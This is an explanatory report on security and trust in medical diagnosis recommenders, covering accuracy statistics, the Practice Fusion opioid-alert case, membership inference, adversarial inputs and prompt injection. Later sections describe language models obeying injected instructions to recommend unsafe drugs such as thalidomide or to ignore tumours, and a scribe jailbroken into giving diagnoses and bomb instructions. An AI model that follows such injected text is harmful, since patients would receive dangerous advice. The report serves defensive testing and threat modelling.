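# Medical diagnosis recommender systems: security, trust and the use of clinicians' responses

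## What a diagnosis recommender does and how its suggestion becomes a decision

A diagnosis recommender is software that takes a patient's data and returns a ranked list of probable diagnoses, usually with a probability beside each one and often with tests or treatments to consider. The term covers the model that produces the results, the data sources that feed it and the screen on which a clinician reads them. In this report, a suggestion is any diagnosis, test or treatment shown on that screen, and a displayed probability is the percentage beside a diagnosis. The clinician, usually a doctor but in many clinics a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, decides what to do with the list.

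In this example, the patient, the hospital and all figures about them are invented. A 58-year-old woman in an emergency department has been short of breath for two days and had a hip operation five weeks ago. Her heart rate is 112, she has a slight fever and her ankles are a little swollen. The recommender lists pulmonary embolism (a blood clot blocking an artery in the lung) at 40%, pneumonia at 35%, heart failure at 15% and "other" at 10%. It also suggests a CT scan of the chest, which would reveal a clot, and an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely.

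### From the patient's data to the record

The process starts before the doctor sees a list of possible diagnoses. A triage nurse types a note and enters the vital signs, the laboratory sends blood results, and the electronic record supplies old diagnoses, current medicines and documents such as a surgeon's letter about a hip. The recommender converts all this into a form its model accepts, and the software ranks the model's results. The screen's designers have already decided how many diagnoses it shows and which ones are grouped under "other".

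The doctor then examines the patient and reads the list, in either order, and responds. A request for the scan goes to radiology, and a prescription goes to the pharmacy. The scan result comes back, and when the patient leaves, someone enters a final diagnosis, often as a code also used for billing and statistics. The software may log that the doctor accepted the suggested scan and declined the drug.

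Months later, the developers may retrain the model on thousands of such records, and the patient's final diagnosis becomes one of the training examples. If the recommender's suggestion helped produce that diagnosis, it is a contaminated label, because the model is partly learning from its own earlier output.

### Three designs and where their numbers come from

The 40% on the screen could come from three kinds of model, and its meaning depends on which.

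In the oldest design, experts write the rules by hand. A hypothetical rule might add three points for pulmonary embolism after recent surgery and one point for a heart rate above 100. A table then converts the total into a percentage, which is either the experts' estimate or the share of earlier patients with that total who had a clot. Anyone can trace the percentage back to the rules that produced it. The rules change only when somebody edits them, and they don't cover combinations of symptoms that their writers did not foresee.

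A classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into categories. Its developers do not write the rules; they train it. A program runs through past records with known diagnoses and adjusts the model's internal weights, over and over, until the outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. Retraining means doing this again with newer records. For a new patient, a typical classifier computes one score *z* for each diagnosis and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

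probability of diagnosis *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*z*) over all diagnoses

Invented scores of 1.39, 1.25, 0.41 and 0 have exponentials of about 4.0, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.0. These add up to 10, so dividing each by the total gives 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%.

Such percentages depend on the hospitals that supplied the records, especially their base rate, the share of patients in a given group who have the disease. A model fitted where one in ten breathless patients had a clot will tend to overstate the risk where one in fifty does. Classifiers can also rank patients badly outside the hospitals where they were developed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cites a sepsis model already in hospital use whose area under the curve was only 0.63 in an external validation, a test on patients from outside the development data. This means that a randomly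 chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% if the scores were random.

The third design uses a language model, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its input, called the prompt, contains the hospital's standing instructions, the doctor's question and the patient's data, all as text. Its output is also text, including any percentages, so a "40%" may be only a plausible continuation that isn't based on a count of patients. Developers can instead run the same prompt a hundred times and count how often pulmonary embolism comes first, or they can attach a separate classifier. The three methods may well give three different numbers. Whichever design a hospital buys, someone has to check its calibration, meaning whether about 40% of the patients given a 40% probability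 have the disease.

Many language-model systems use document retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of guidelines or journal articles for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model writes its answer. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues explain in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* that this lets the operator keep answers current by extending the collection instead of retraining the model. Even with retrieval, the percentages the system gives are not frequencies.

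*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a working diagnosis recommender. The system transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient and passes the text to two components, one that searches more than 1,000 clinical guidelines and one that proposes diagnoses. The doctor sees a list of possible diagnoses that changes as the conversation goes on, with brief reasons, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The manufacturer used OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, without further training on medical data.

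A model that retrieves sources and writes fluently about medicine can still give unsafe advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models, some with retrieval, on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in roughly 8% to 9%. About three quarters of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Recommending nothing would have been worse than using any of the models, with severe harm possible in more than a quarter of cases. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these rates may not apply to current models.

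### History and present use

The designs arrived in roughly that order. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford wrote MYCIN, an expert system with hundreds of hand-written rules for choosing antibiotics, and a group in Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1 for diagnosis across internal medicine. Neither became part of routine care. A team in Leeds was already using the records of earlier patients to calculate the probable causes of abdominal pain, a precursor of today's classifiers. Drug alerts, which use simpler rules to warn of an allergy or an interaction, did spread as hospitals moved prescribing onto computers, and prescribers came to dismiss them in large numbers. Classifiers for sepsis and for medical images followed in the 2010s as electronic records and digital scans accumulated. Language models reached clinicians after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, often because individual doctors opened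 them in a browser rather than because a hospital had bought them.

Surveys from 2026 found that far fewer doctors use AI for diagnosis than use it at all. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians had at least one AI application in their practice, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes awareness as well as use. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found that 522 of 1,004 general practitioners in Britain used generative AI in clinical work. Of those users, 28% (about 14% of all respondents) used it for differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.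 The respondents were a convenience sample from one website for doctors, so the national figure could be different.

Use at individual hospitals can be well above this. At the US hospital that Bagla and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2025, 36 of 54 clinicians caring for inpatients used AI, although the hospital had not endorsed any tool. Of those 36, 31 used it to generate differential diagnoses. Most did so in under a quarter of their encounters.

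Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a study in the medical journal JAMA of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions with references to the literature. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 clinicians sent it 271 million queries, and monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of physicians' queries, and treatment and management for 33.1%. The company supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors. According to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026), the same study found that 88% of emergency doctors' queries were outside their own specialty. Emergency doctors see every kind of illness, which helps explain the figure, but it still suggests that many of them ask about fields where they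 are less able to spot a bad answer. Thompson's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 US clinicians in which 89% had used AI for work in the past year but only 20% had received any formal training in it.

Much of this use consists of typing questions into a separate service. A list that appears automatically in the patient's record, as in the invented emergency department, reaches doctors even when they don't want help.

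### How to count a recommender's hits and misses

Suppose the invented hospital sets its recommender to flag every patient whose displayed probability of pulmonary embolism is 20% or more. Of 1,000 breathless patients, 100 have a clot, a base rate of 10%. The recommender flags 90 of those 100, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, is 90%. It does not flag 720 of the 900 patients without a clot, so its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, is 80%. The other 180 are false positives, patients who are flagged but do not have the disease.

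A doctor looking at a flag wants to know something else, namely how many flagged patients have a clot. This is the positive predictive value, and here it is 90 out of 270, or 33%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The result of this formula depends heavily on the base rate. If the hospital lends the same system to a walk-in clinic where only 2% of breathless patients have a clot, the flag loses most of its value, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

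| Invented site | Patients with a clot, per 1,000 | Correct flags | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 100 | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Walk-in clinic | 20 | 18 | 196 | 8% |

Vendors often quote sensitivity and specificity alone. Sánchez cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an automated system for detecting retinopathy, a disease of the retina, reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. Those are good results, but a clinic also needs to know how common retinopathy is among its patients to work out how many of its alarms will be false. Papers on machine learning often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

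### What the clinician can do with a suggestion

The doctor can accept, modify or reject the advice. Accepting it means ordering the scan and starting the anticoagulant. Modifying it could mean, for instance, ordering the scan but holding back the drug until the result is in. A doctor who rejects it orders neither and might treat the patient for pneumonia instead. Modifying and rejecting both count as an override.

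A doctor can make two errors in responding to a suggestion. A wrong acceptance occurs when the doctor accepts an incorrect suggestion, such as settling on pulmonary embolism because it heads the list when the patient has pneumonia. A wrong rejection occurs when the doctor rejects a correct suggestion, such as ruling out pulmonary embolism when the patient does have it.

It is fairer to judge a suggested test or treatment by whether it made sense given what the doctor could know at the time than by how it turned out. If the 40% figure is accurate, six in ten scans of such patients will find no clot, but ordering the scan can still be right every time. Wu and colleagues used this standard when they had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions by whether the benefit of each outweighed its harm.

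A correct suggestion does not guarantee a correct decision. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Cusacovich and colleagues report a more encouraging result from 260 simulated consultations with 13 family doctors. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the recommender and 62.3% without it. But the comparison group had no reference works to consult, which favours the system, and the system's manufacturer is among the paper's listed affiliations.

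The same trial also shows why wrong acceptances are hard to count. When the system's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it. When the software generated the suggestion but hid it, they still agreed in 38.8%, because they had made the same mistake unaided. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could come from seeing the suggestion, and in a trial of this size it could also be chance (P = .09). Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice against other evidence, would produce such a difference.

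### Three different problems

Suppose the invented patient does have a clot, and the doctor sends her home with antibiotics. One possible cause is that somebody deliberately changed the system's output. For example, a line of text hidden in a scanned letter could have led the language model to rank pulmonary embolism last, so that the doctor correctly read the 4% on the screen but the figure was false. Protecting against this means controlling who can write to the system's inputs and testing the system with simulated attacks before others attack it.

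It is also possible that nobody interfered. The screen may have shown the system's unaltered estimate of 40% for a clot, and the doctor took it to mean "probably not a clot", or saw the fever, noticed pneumonia ranked close behind and stopped looking. No security measure would have helped, but a better display, a check on what the percentages mean, or practice at noticing when the list doesn't fit the patient might have.

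The doctor's rejection can also harm other patients later. It goes into the record with "pneumonia" as the final diagnosis, and if a different hospital finds the clot, nobody corrects the entry. At the next retraining, the record serves as an example of a breathless patient, five weeks after surgery, who had no clot. One such record changes little, but a few hundred could lower the probability displayed for the next similar patient from 40% to 25%, even with no attacker involved and every doctor reading the screen correctly.

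## Working out who could manipulate the system and what they would gain

A hospital that wants to protect its recommender against deliberate interference starts by writing a threat model. This is a list of what needs protection, who might interfere with it, what access each person has, and where they could act on the path from the patient's data to the record. A doctor who uses the system, someone who maintains it and a security specialist can draft it together. They should review it whenever the hospital adds a data source or changes supplier.

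### What to protect and from whom

In the invented emergency department, the first priority is to protect the ranking. The diagnoses, their displayed probabilities and the suggested tests should be what the model produces from the patient's true data. The system must also be available when a doctor needs it, and patients' data must stay private, including the old records that the developers used for training. These aims can conflict. If staff switch the recommender off at the first sign of tampering, they protect the ranking but doctors can't use the system, so the threat model should name the person who makes that decision.

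The people who might manipulate the system differ mostly in the access they start with. Criminals have none and must steal a password or find a flaw in the software, usually to demand a ransom or sell records. Insiders already have a login and might want to hide a mistake or take a bribe. The supplier can change the product at every hospital with one update. A drug company rarely has access, but it can pay someone who does. Patients decide what to tell the triage nurse and which letters to bring, and a few want a particular drug or a diagnosis that supports a claim for compensation.

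| Step on the path | Who could act there | What they could change | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage note and outside letters | Patient, sender of the letter | Reported symptoms, or hidden text that a language model follows as an instruction (prompt injection) | A drug, a payment |
| Electronic record and test results | Staff, criminal with a stolen login | Test values, old diagnoses | A hidden mistake, a ransom |
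| Training data and shared guidelines | Staff with editing rights, supplier | False or biased material (data poisoning) | Sales, sabotage |
| Model and screen | Supplier, hospital's software staff | The ranking, or which options appear | Sales, a sponsor's fee |
| Final diagnosis and billing code | Doctor, billing staff | The recorded disease | A higher payment from the insurer |

Many of the people in the table could manipulate the system without breaking in. Patients can bring letters and suppliers can send updates, so a threat model that covers only intruders would miss many of them. In the United States, a supplier used its ordinary access to its own product to promote opioids for almost three years.

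### The Practice Fusion case

Practice Fusion, a company in San Francisco, gave doctors' offices a free cloud-based electronic record. Part of its income came from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that appeared while a doctor had a patient's record open. US prosecutors described what happened in two Justice Department documents, the *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, and the *Information* (2020), which contains the criminal charges. In both, the paying company is called "Pharma Co. X". That company was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which pleaded guilty to its part in November 2020, according to the Justice Department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

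Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in autumn 2013. They considered a tool to screen patients for a history of substance abuse, then dropped it in favour of an alert that would sell more extended-release opioids. These drugs act over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release ones. By March 2015 doctors had grown wary of high doses, and the average dose of Purdue's leading product was falling. Practice Fusion calculated that an alert could bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and discuss that figure with the client instead.

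The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data. The money came in equal shares from the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands. Both companies agreed in writing to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product. In its notes of the first design call, however, Practice Fusion defined success as increased prescriptions of Purdue's drugs.

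A marketing director at Purdue, who was not a physician, had already asked for extended-release opioids to appear in the alert. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing them, approved the change. In a guideline published two weeks into the contract, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if they used opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read the guideline and left its recommendations out of the alert.

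The alert went live in early July 2016 and had three parts. The software first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient had two scores of 4 or more within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire. Finally, it prompted the doctor to write a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments in alphabetical order. The menu gave opioid therapy, with extended-release drugs named in brackets, the same prominence as physical therapy, ordinary painkillers and surgery. Doctors saw the same menu for patients who had never taken an opioid.

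By 30 November 2016 the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. At a meeting that December, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescribing was shifting towards extended-release opioids. It also presented data in which those drugs had reduced pain in only 39.17% of patients, the worst result of the five drug groups it compared. A Purdue lawyer who attended considered pausing the programme, but it ran until spring 2019, by which time the alert had appeared more than 230 million times.

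The number of prescriptions the alert caused is less certain than the other facts of the case. Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors inferred tens of thousands of additional prescriptions from this difference, but that figure appears only in the charges, not in the admitted facts. Two parts of the alert appeared only for patients with repeated or chronic pain, so the doctors who saw those parts may already have had more such patients. Prosecutors did not explain in the Information how they allowed for this.

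Clinicians had little chance of noticing the manipulation. The menu contained no false claims or brand names. Purdue did not need to name its own product, because by its own account it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids and would gain from almost any growth in the category. The alert also resembled an ordinary quality reminder, since a federal measure called for doctors to write a follow-up plan for patients in pain. A doctor who knew the CDC guideline could have ignored the opioid option, but would have had no reason to suspect that a marketing department had paid for it. Doctors treating one patient at a time also could not see a shift spread over thousands of prescribers.

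The companies presented a poster at a public symposium reporting that the share of care plans with opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They left out actual opioid prescriptions, the source of the money and the marketers' part in the design. According to the US attorney in Vermont, whom Mann (2020) quoted on NPR, Purdue had also rejected a plan to put addiction warnings in the pop-ups.

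Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. A little over $26 million of this was a criminal fine and forfeiture for the opioid alert. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including claims over thirteen other sponsored alerts and over how the company had obtained certification for its software. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid scheme, and no court ruled on the other claims. None of its executives were prosecuted. A federal judge sentenced Purdue in April 2026, and prosecutors had charged only the company in that case too, according to AP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026).

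Passwords and firewalls would not have prevented any of this. A hospital can instead use its contract to require the supplier to disclose who paid for each suggestion and which guideline supports it, and to require approval from the hospital's own clinicians before changes go live. The settlement with Practice Fusion similarly required an independent organisation to approve every sponsored alert. But in 2022 prosecutors alleged that the company had denied this organisation adequate access to information and witnesses, and had failed to replace it after it resigned. The Justice Department's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* records that the company denied a breach, paid $200,000 and accepted an eleven-week extension of the agreement.

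### Whether anyone would attack the model itself

Practice Fusion's alert followed rules that people had written, and the companies corrupted it by editing the menu. Interfering with a trained model from outside takes more skill. One method is to use an adversarial example, which is an input, such as a scan, with changes that a person wouldn't notice but that make the model misclassify it.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Finlayson and colleagues, argues that the American payment system gives people a reason to carry out such attacks. Many US providers earn a fee for each service, and insurers decide which claims to pay. Some providers already pick the billing codes that bring in the most money. If an insurer used software to check claims against patients' scans, a provider could profit by altering a scan until the software confirmed the disease.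 A company seeking approval for a drug would face a similar temptation if software judged the results of its trial. In both cases, whoever has the motive also supplies the input, so they don't need to break into the system. *Human, All Too Human?*, a 2021 review of AI in medical imaging, also lists altered reimbursement among the possible effects of manipulated inputs.

The usual objection is that few malicious attacks on diagnostic models in clinical use have been documented. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned from incentives and their own demonstrations. A dishonest provider also has easier options that require no knowledge of machine learning, such as entering a different code or billing for a scan that never took place.

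The reply is a good reason not to spend the whole security budget on altered pixels, but it is weak evidence that nobody tries to alter them. A hospital that keeps no original copy of a scan cannot tell tampering from an ordinary model error. The Practice Fusion case shows that a motive exists, since a company paid almost $1 million to influence what doctors saw on their screens. Nobody knows how often trained diagnostic models are attacked, so a hospital should treat any annual rate in its threat model as a guess. It can at least store each input unaltered, with its source and arrival time, so that investigators can rerun suspicious cases.

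### How a probability can reveal who was in the training data

An attacker may use the displayed probabilities to learn about patients without changing the ranking. A model is usually a little more confident about records it was trained on. A membership inference attack uses this difference to work out whether a particular person's record was among them.

Suppose an attacker has stolen the invented patient's blood results and can query the hospital's classifier. For those results, it returns a 97.3% probability of pulmonary embolism. The attacker then trains several similar models on other people's records, and these return between 70% and 80% for the same results. The gap suggests that her record was in the hospital model's training data. An exact score helps the attacker more than a rounded one, and the word "high" would help much less.

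The attacker's own models are called shadow models. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) explains that the attacker knows which records were used to train each one, and so can train another classifier to recognise the pattern of confidence that marks a record as a member of the training set. The attack works best on an overfitted model, which has learned the peculiarities of its training records and does noticeably worse on new patients.

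Earlier studies averaged the attack's success over all patients and found it no better than chance. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten, Jungmann and colleagues, Nature, June 2026) measured the risk for each patient separately. The researchers attacked models trained on seven established medical datasets, including images, electronic records and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). One dataset contained 21,799 ECGs and another 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. The attacks failed for a large proportion of the data, but the researchers could link some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), which doesn't give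 the number of patients at such high risk.

Patients from groups with few records in the training data were over-represented among those at greatest risk, and larger models leaked more than smaller ones. The researchers used anonymised datasets, but this gave no protection because the attacker already holds the target's data and only wants to know whether the model has processed it. Antipov's *ИИ ставит диагнозы, а заодно сдаёт пациентов* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, points out that the attacker may need only part of a record.

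Whether this matters depends on who else is in the training data. Membership in the invented hospital's dataset would reveal only that the woman had once gone there short of breath, but membership in a dataset made up entirely of Huntington's patients would reveal her diagnosis. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) objects that an attacker can prove a confidential fact only if the training data covers an entire population, in which case everyone's membership is already known. That is a fair limit, but an insurer setting a premium doesn't need proof. A higher probability that an applicant has had cancer could be enough to raise the premium.

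The attack is also demanding. According to TUM, it requires access to the model, data about the target, and computers running models trained on the same type of data. *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on healthcare AI, tested ECG models and found them as vulnerable as ordinary image classifiers when the attacker had plenty of suitable data and knew the model's design. It concluded that current attacks may not pose a severe privacy risk to ECG diagnosis when the attacker has the more limited means of a typical cybercriminal. Language models can also leak membership information. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small but measurable difference between members and non-members of the training data in a model that answers clinical questions.

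The same memory of individual patients may cause wrong diagnoses even without an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that including a patient's old records in training also shifts the probabilities a model gives for that patient's later records, even when the patient's health has changed. In some cases, the model's output may therefore reflect the patient's identity instead of the disease. The invented hospital retrains on its own patients, many of whom return, so it should check whether the system performs differently for returning patients than for new ones.

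One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to set a provable limit on how much the model can reveal about any one record. Knolle told Physics World that the method preserves diagnostic accuracy but that few hospitals use it. A buyer should still ask for accuracy figures with and without it, especially for small groups of patients, because noise that hides one unusual record can also hide a rare pattern of disease. Limiting who can query the model, and how often, also helps. Rounding the scores shown on screen does little if another program can still request the exact ones.

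### Ranking the risks

A threat model soon contains more risks than a hospital can deal with at once. A simple way to begin ordering them is to calculate the reach of each, meaning the number of patients it could affect before anyone discovers it:

reach = patients affected per day × days until discovery

An altered record affects one patient, while an altered guideline in a shared collection affects every patient for whom the system uses it. As an invented example, if the system uses the guideline for 200 patients a day and the hospital finds the change after 30 days, the change will have affected 6,000 patients, assuming that no patient comes twice.

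| Interference | Patients per day | Days until discovery | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in one patient's letter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ransom attack that shuts the system down | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Altered shared guideline | 200 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Supplier's update at 20 similar hospitals | 4,000 | 30 | 120,000 |

Practice Fusion's alert appeared during 21 million visits in its first 147 days, or about 143,000 a day, which shows how many visits a supplier can reach.

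Attacks that reach the same number of patients can do different amounts of harm. Doctors know when the system is down and can work without it, but they may trust a false ranking. An attack also does not change the suggestion for every patient it reaches. If the altered guideline changes the leading suggestion for 5% of the 6,000 patients, it affects 300. Suppose the hospital also expects ten tampered letters a year, each of which changes the suggestion for one patient. The guideline is then the greater risk if someone alters it more than once in 30 years. Nobody at the hospital can know how often that will happen, but staff can discover an altered guideline sooner by comparing every shared document with an approved copy once a week. The guideline would then stay in use for at most seven days and reach at most 1,400 patients instead of 6,000.

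## Testing the system against manipulated patient records and prompts

A hospital can protect its shared guidelines by comparing them with approved copies, but it has no approved copy of a new patient's letters, scans and notes. Someone who wants to change the ranking of diagnoses for one patient can slightly alter an image or a set of measurements, put a false statement in a note or, if the recommender uses a language model, hide an instruction in the text. These attacks work for different reasons, so a defence against one may not stop the others.

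### Why altered input changes the ranking

A classifier adds up the contributions of many inputs. If someone shifts all of them at once, each in the direction that favours the same diagnosis, the total can move a long way although no single value looks odd. In the simplest model, where each input has a fixed weight, the limit is:

largest change in score = size of each shift × sum of the weights, ignoring their signs

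For the invented patient, pulmonary embolism had a score of 1.39 and pneumonia 1.25. Suppose someone shifts ten of her measurements slightly, and each shift lowers the embolism score by 0.01 and raises the pneumonia score by 0.01. The scores become 1.29 and 1.35, and the displayed probabilities change from 40% and 35% to 36% and 39%, which puts pneumonia at the top of the list. A scan has far more than ten inputs, so the change to each pixel can be much smaller.

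A false statement about the patient can mislead a recommender of any design, even when the software works correctly, because no recommender can examine her. If someone wrongly writes in the triage note that she has had no operation, a hand-written rule does not add its points for recent surgery, and a trained model is less likely to rank a clot first.

Language models may also elaborate on the falsehood. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a study in which researchers wrote fictional cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. The models often explained the made-up detail confidently, in up to 83% of cases without safeguards according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A one-line warning in the prompt reduced the errors sharply but did not eliminate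 them.

The supposed author of a false statement matters too. Science-Based Medicine describes a study of 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, in which the models accepted misinformation far more readily when it was in a physician's voice. A forged surgeon's letter may therefore do more damage than a patient's own false claim. (Models can also give way to a real doctor's sincere but mistaken opinion, which is a different problem.)

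Hidden instructions work only on language models. The hospital's standing instructions and the patient's letter are in the same prompt, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the user types the instruction, from indirect prompt injection, where the instruction is in material that someone else supplied. The doctor may never see an indirect instruction.

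The malicious instruction can also be placed inside an image. For *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann and colleagues showed models images of a liver with a cancerous lesion and told them, in the prompt or in an image, to ignore the lesion. According to the 2024 preprint, they also measured how well each model found lesions without such an instruction. If a model would have missed a lesion anyway, its failure to report the lesion doesn't show that the attack worked.

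### The JAMA Network Open study

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, measured how often a prompt injection led a model to recommend an unsafe treatment. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient, such as a pregnant woman with nausea or a man with a tension headache, asks for advice, and chose an unsuitable treatment for each. The treatments ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient.

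Each conversation had six turns. A program added the injection to the patient's message at the third turn, and the researchers checked the model's main recommendation at the fourth and its follow-up advice at the sixth. Some injections tailored the unsafe treatment to the patient's situation, and others cited invented guidelines or studies. The team ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the injection, for a total of 216 conversations. Half were controls, so the main success rate of 94.4% represents 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection.

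| Model | Unsafe at turn 4, with injection | Unsafe at turn 6, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 | 75 of 108 |

Only 4 of the 108 controls contained the unsafe recommendation at turn 4, so the injections caused nearly all of the unsafe recommendations in the attacked conversations. At turn 6, 18 of the 36 attacked conversations in the opioid scenarios still contained unsuitable advice, but so did 10 of the 36 controls. The injections therefore account for only about 22 percentage points of the 50% rate.

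The abstract also gives a success rate of 91.7%, or 33 of 36, for the most dangerous scenarios. But the study had five such scenarios, with 45 attacked conversations in total. Of the six failures the paper describes, three were refusals to recommend thalidomide and three were in scenarios about opioids for a cough, which belong to the middle harm level. The correct figure for the most dangerous group therefore appears to be 42 of 45, or 93.3%, and 91.7% the figure for the middle group. The difference hardly changes the conclusion, but anyone quoting the figure should know about it.

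In October 2025 the researchers tried a refined version of the attack on three larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and in none of the controls. Five runs per model are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%. Nobody seems to have published a retest of these scenarios on newer models, and Lee and colleagues warn that model updates may change the results.

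The attacker also needed considerable access. In the test on the larger models, malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before it reached the model. A compromised browser extension could do this, but someone who only sends the hospital a letter could not. The study included no clinician who might have stopped the prescription. It is good evidence that the models followed injected instructions that reached them, but it did not measure how often a hidden line in a scanned letter would change a hospital's ranking.

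### Systems that choose the next question

Some recommenders ask one question at a time and use each answer to choose the next question. A false answer can therefore distort both the calculation and the choice of later questions. If the invented patient's first answers point towards an infection, the system might ask about cough and fever and never ask about recent surgery.

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked a system that chose among 50 questions from a US health survey and predicted whether the person would die within four years. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. In this case, the system was rewarded for predicting accurately from few questions. It made a prognosis rather than a diagnosis, but a diagnostic system could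 choose its questions in the same way.

Liu took 1,000 people whom the system had classified correctly and altered their answers with six attack methods. On average, the methods reversed between 33% and 65% of the predictions. These averages include changes so large that a 20-year-old could become a 60-year-old, which Liu concedes would be easy to spot. The smallest changes reversed 18% to 37% of the predictions. The attacker had full knowledge of the model, which few outsiders would have. But Liu cites an earlier experiment on other systems in which attackers saw only the systems' outputs, trained a substitute model on them and misled the original with over 84% of the inputs they prepared.

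The attacks had to satisfy 247 rules of medical plausibility, for example that a pregnant patient must be female and between 15 and 50. Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in producing plausible cases, but this is the share of combinations of attack method and size (41 of 42) that passed a first check on the range of values. It doesn't measure how many of the altered patients would have convinced a doctor. Liu counted only changed predictions, so the study doesn't show how often the attacks made the system skip an important question. A hospital testing such a system should record the questions it asks as well as the final ranking.

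### The Heidi dispute

Heidi is an Australian AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. In 2026 it was the subject of a public argument about how much a successful attack in a test proves. The Otago Daily Times reported that about 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff were using it in New Zealand's emergency departments. Mindgard, an American security-testing company, announced that it had made the scribe offer diagnoses, which it is not meant to do, and give instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine. The testers had only typed prompts, which led the software to change the standing instructions that set its limits. Mindgard said a technically savvy clinician could plausibly do the same.

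Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, replied that no user had come to harm and that the test had exposed no patient data. He said a user would have to deliberately manipulate their own session and then act on the answer, which is possible with any general-purpose AI. He also said the company had found the problem and prepared fixes before Mindgard contacted it. Health New Zealand, the public health service, called the problem a "minor issue" confined to a test session.

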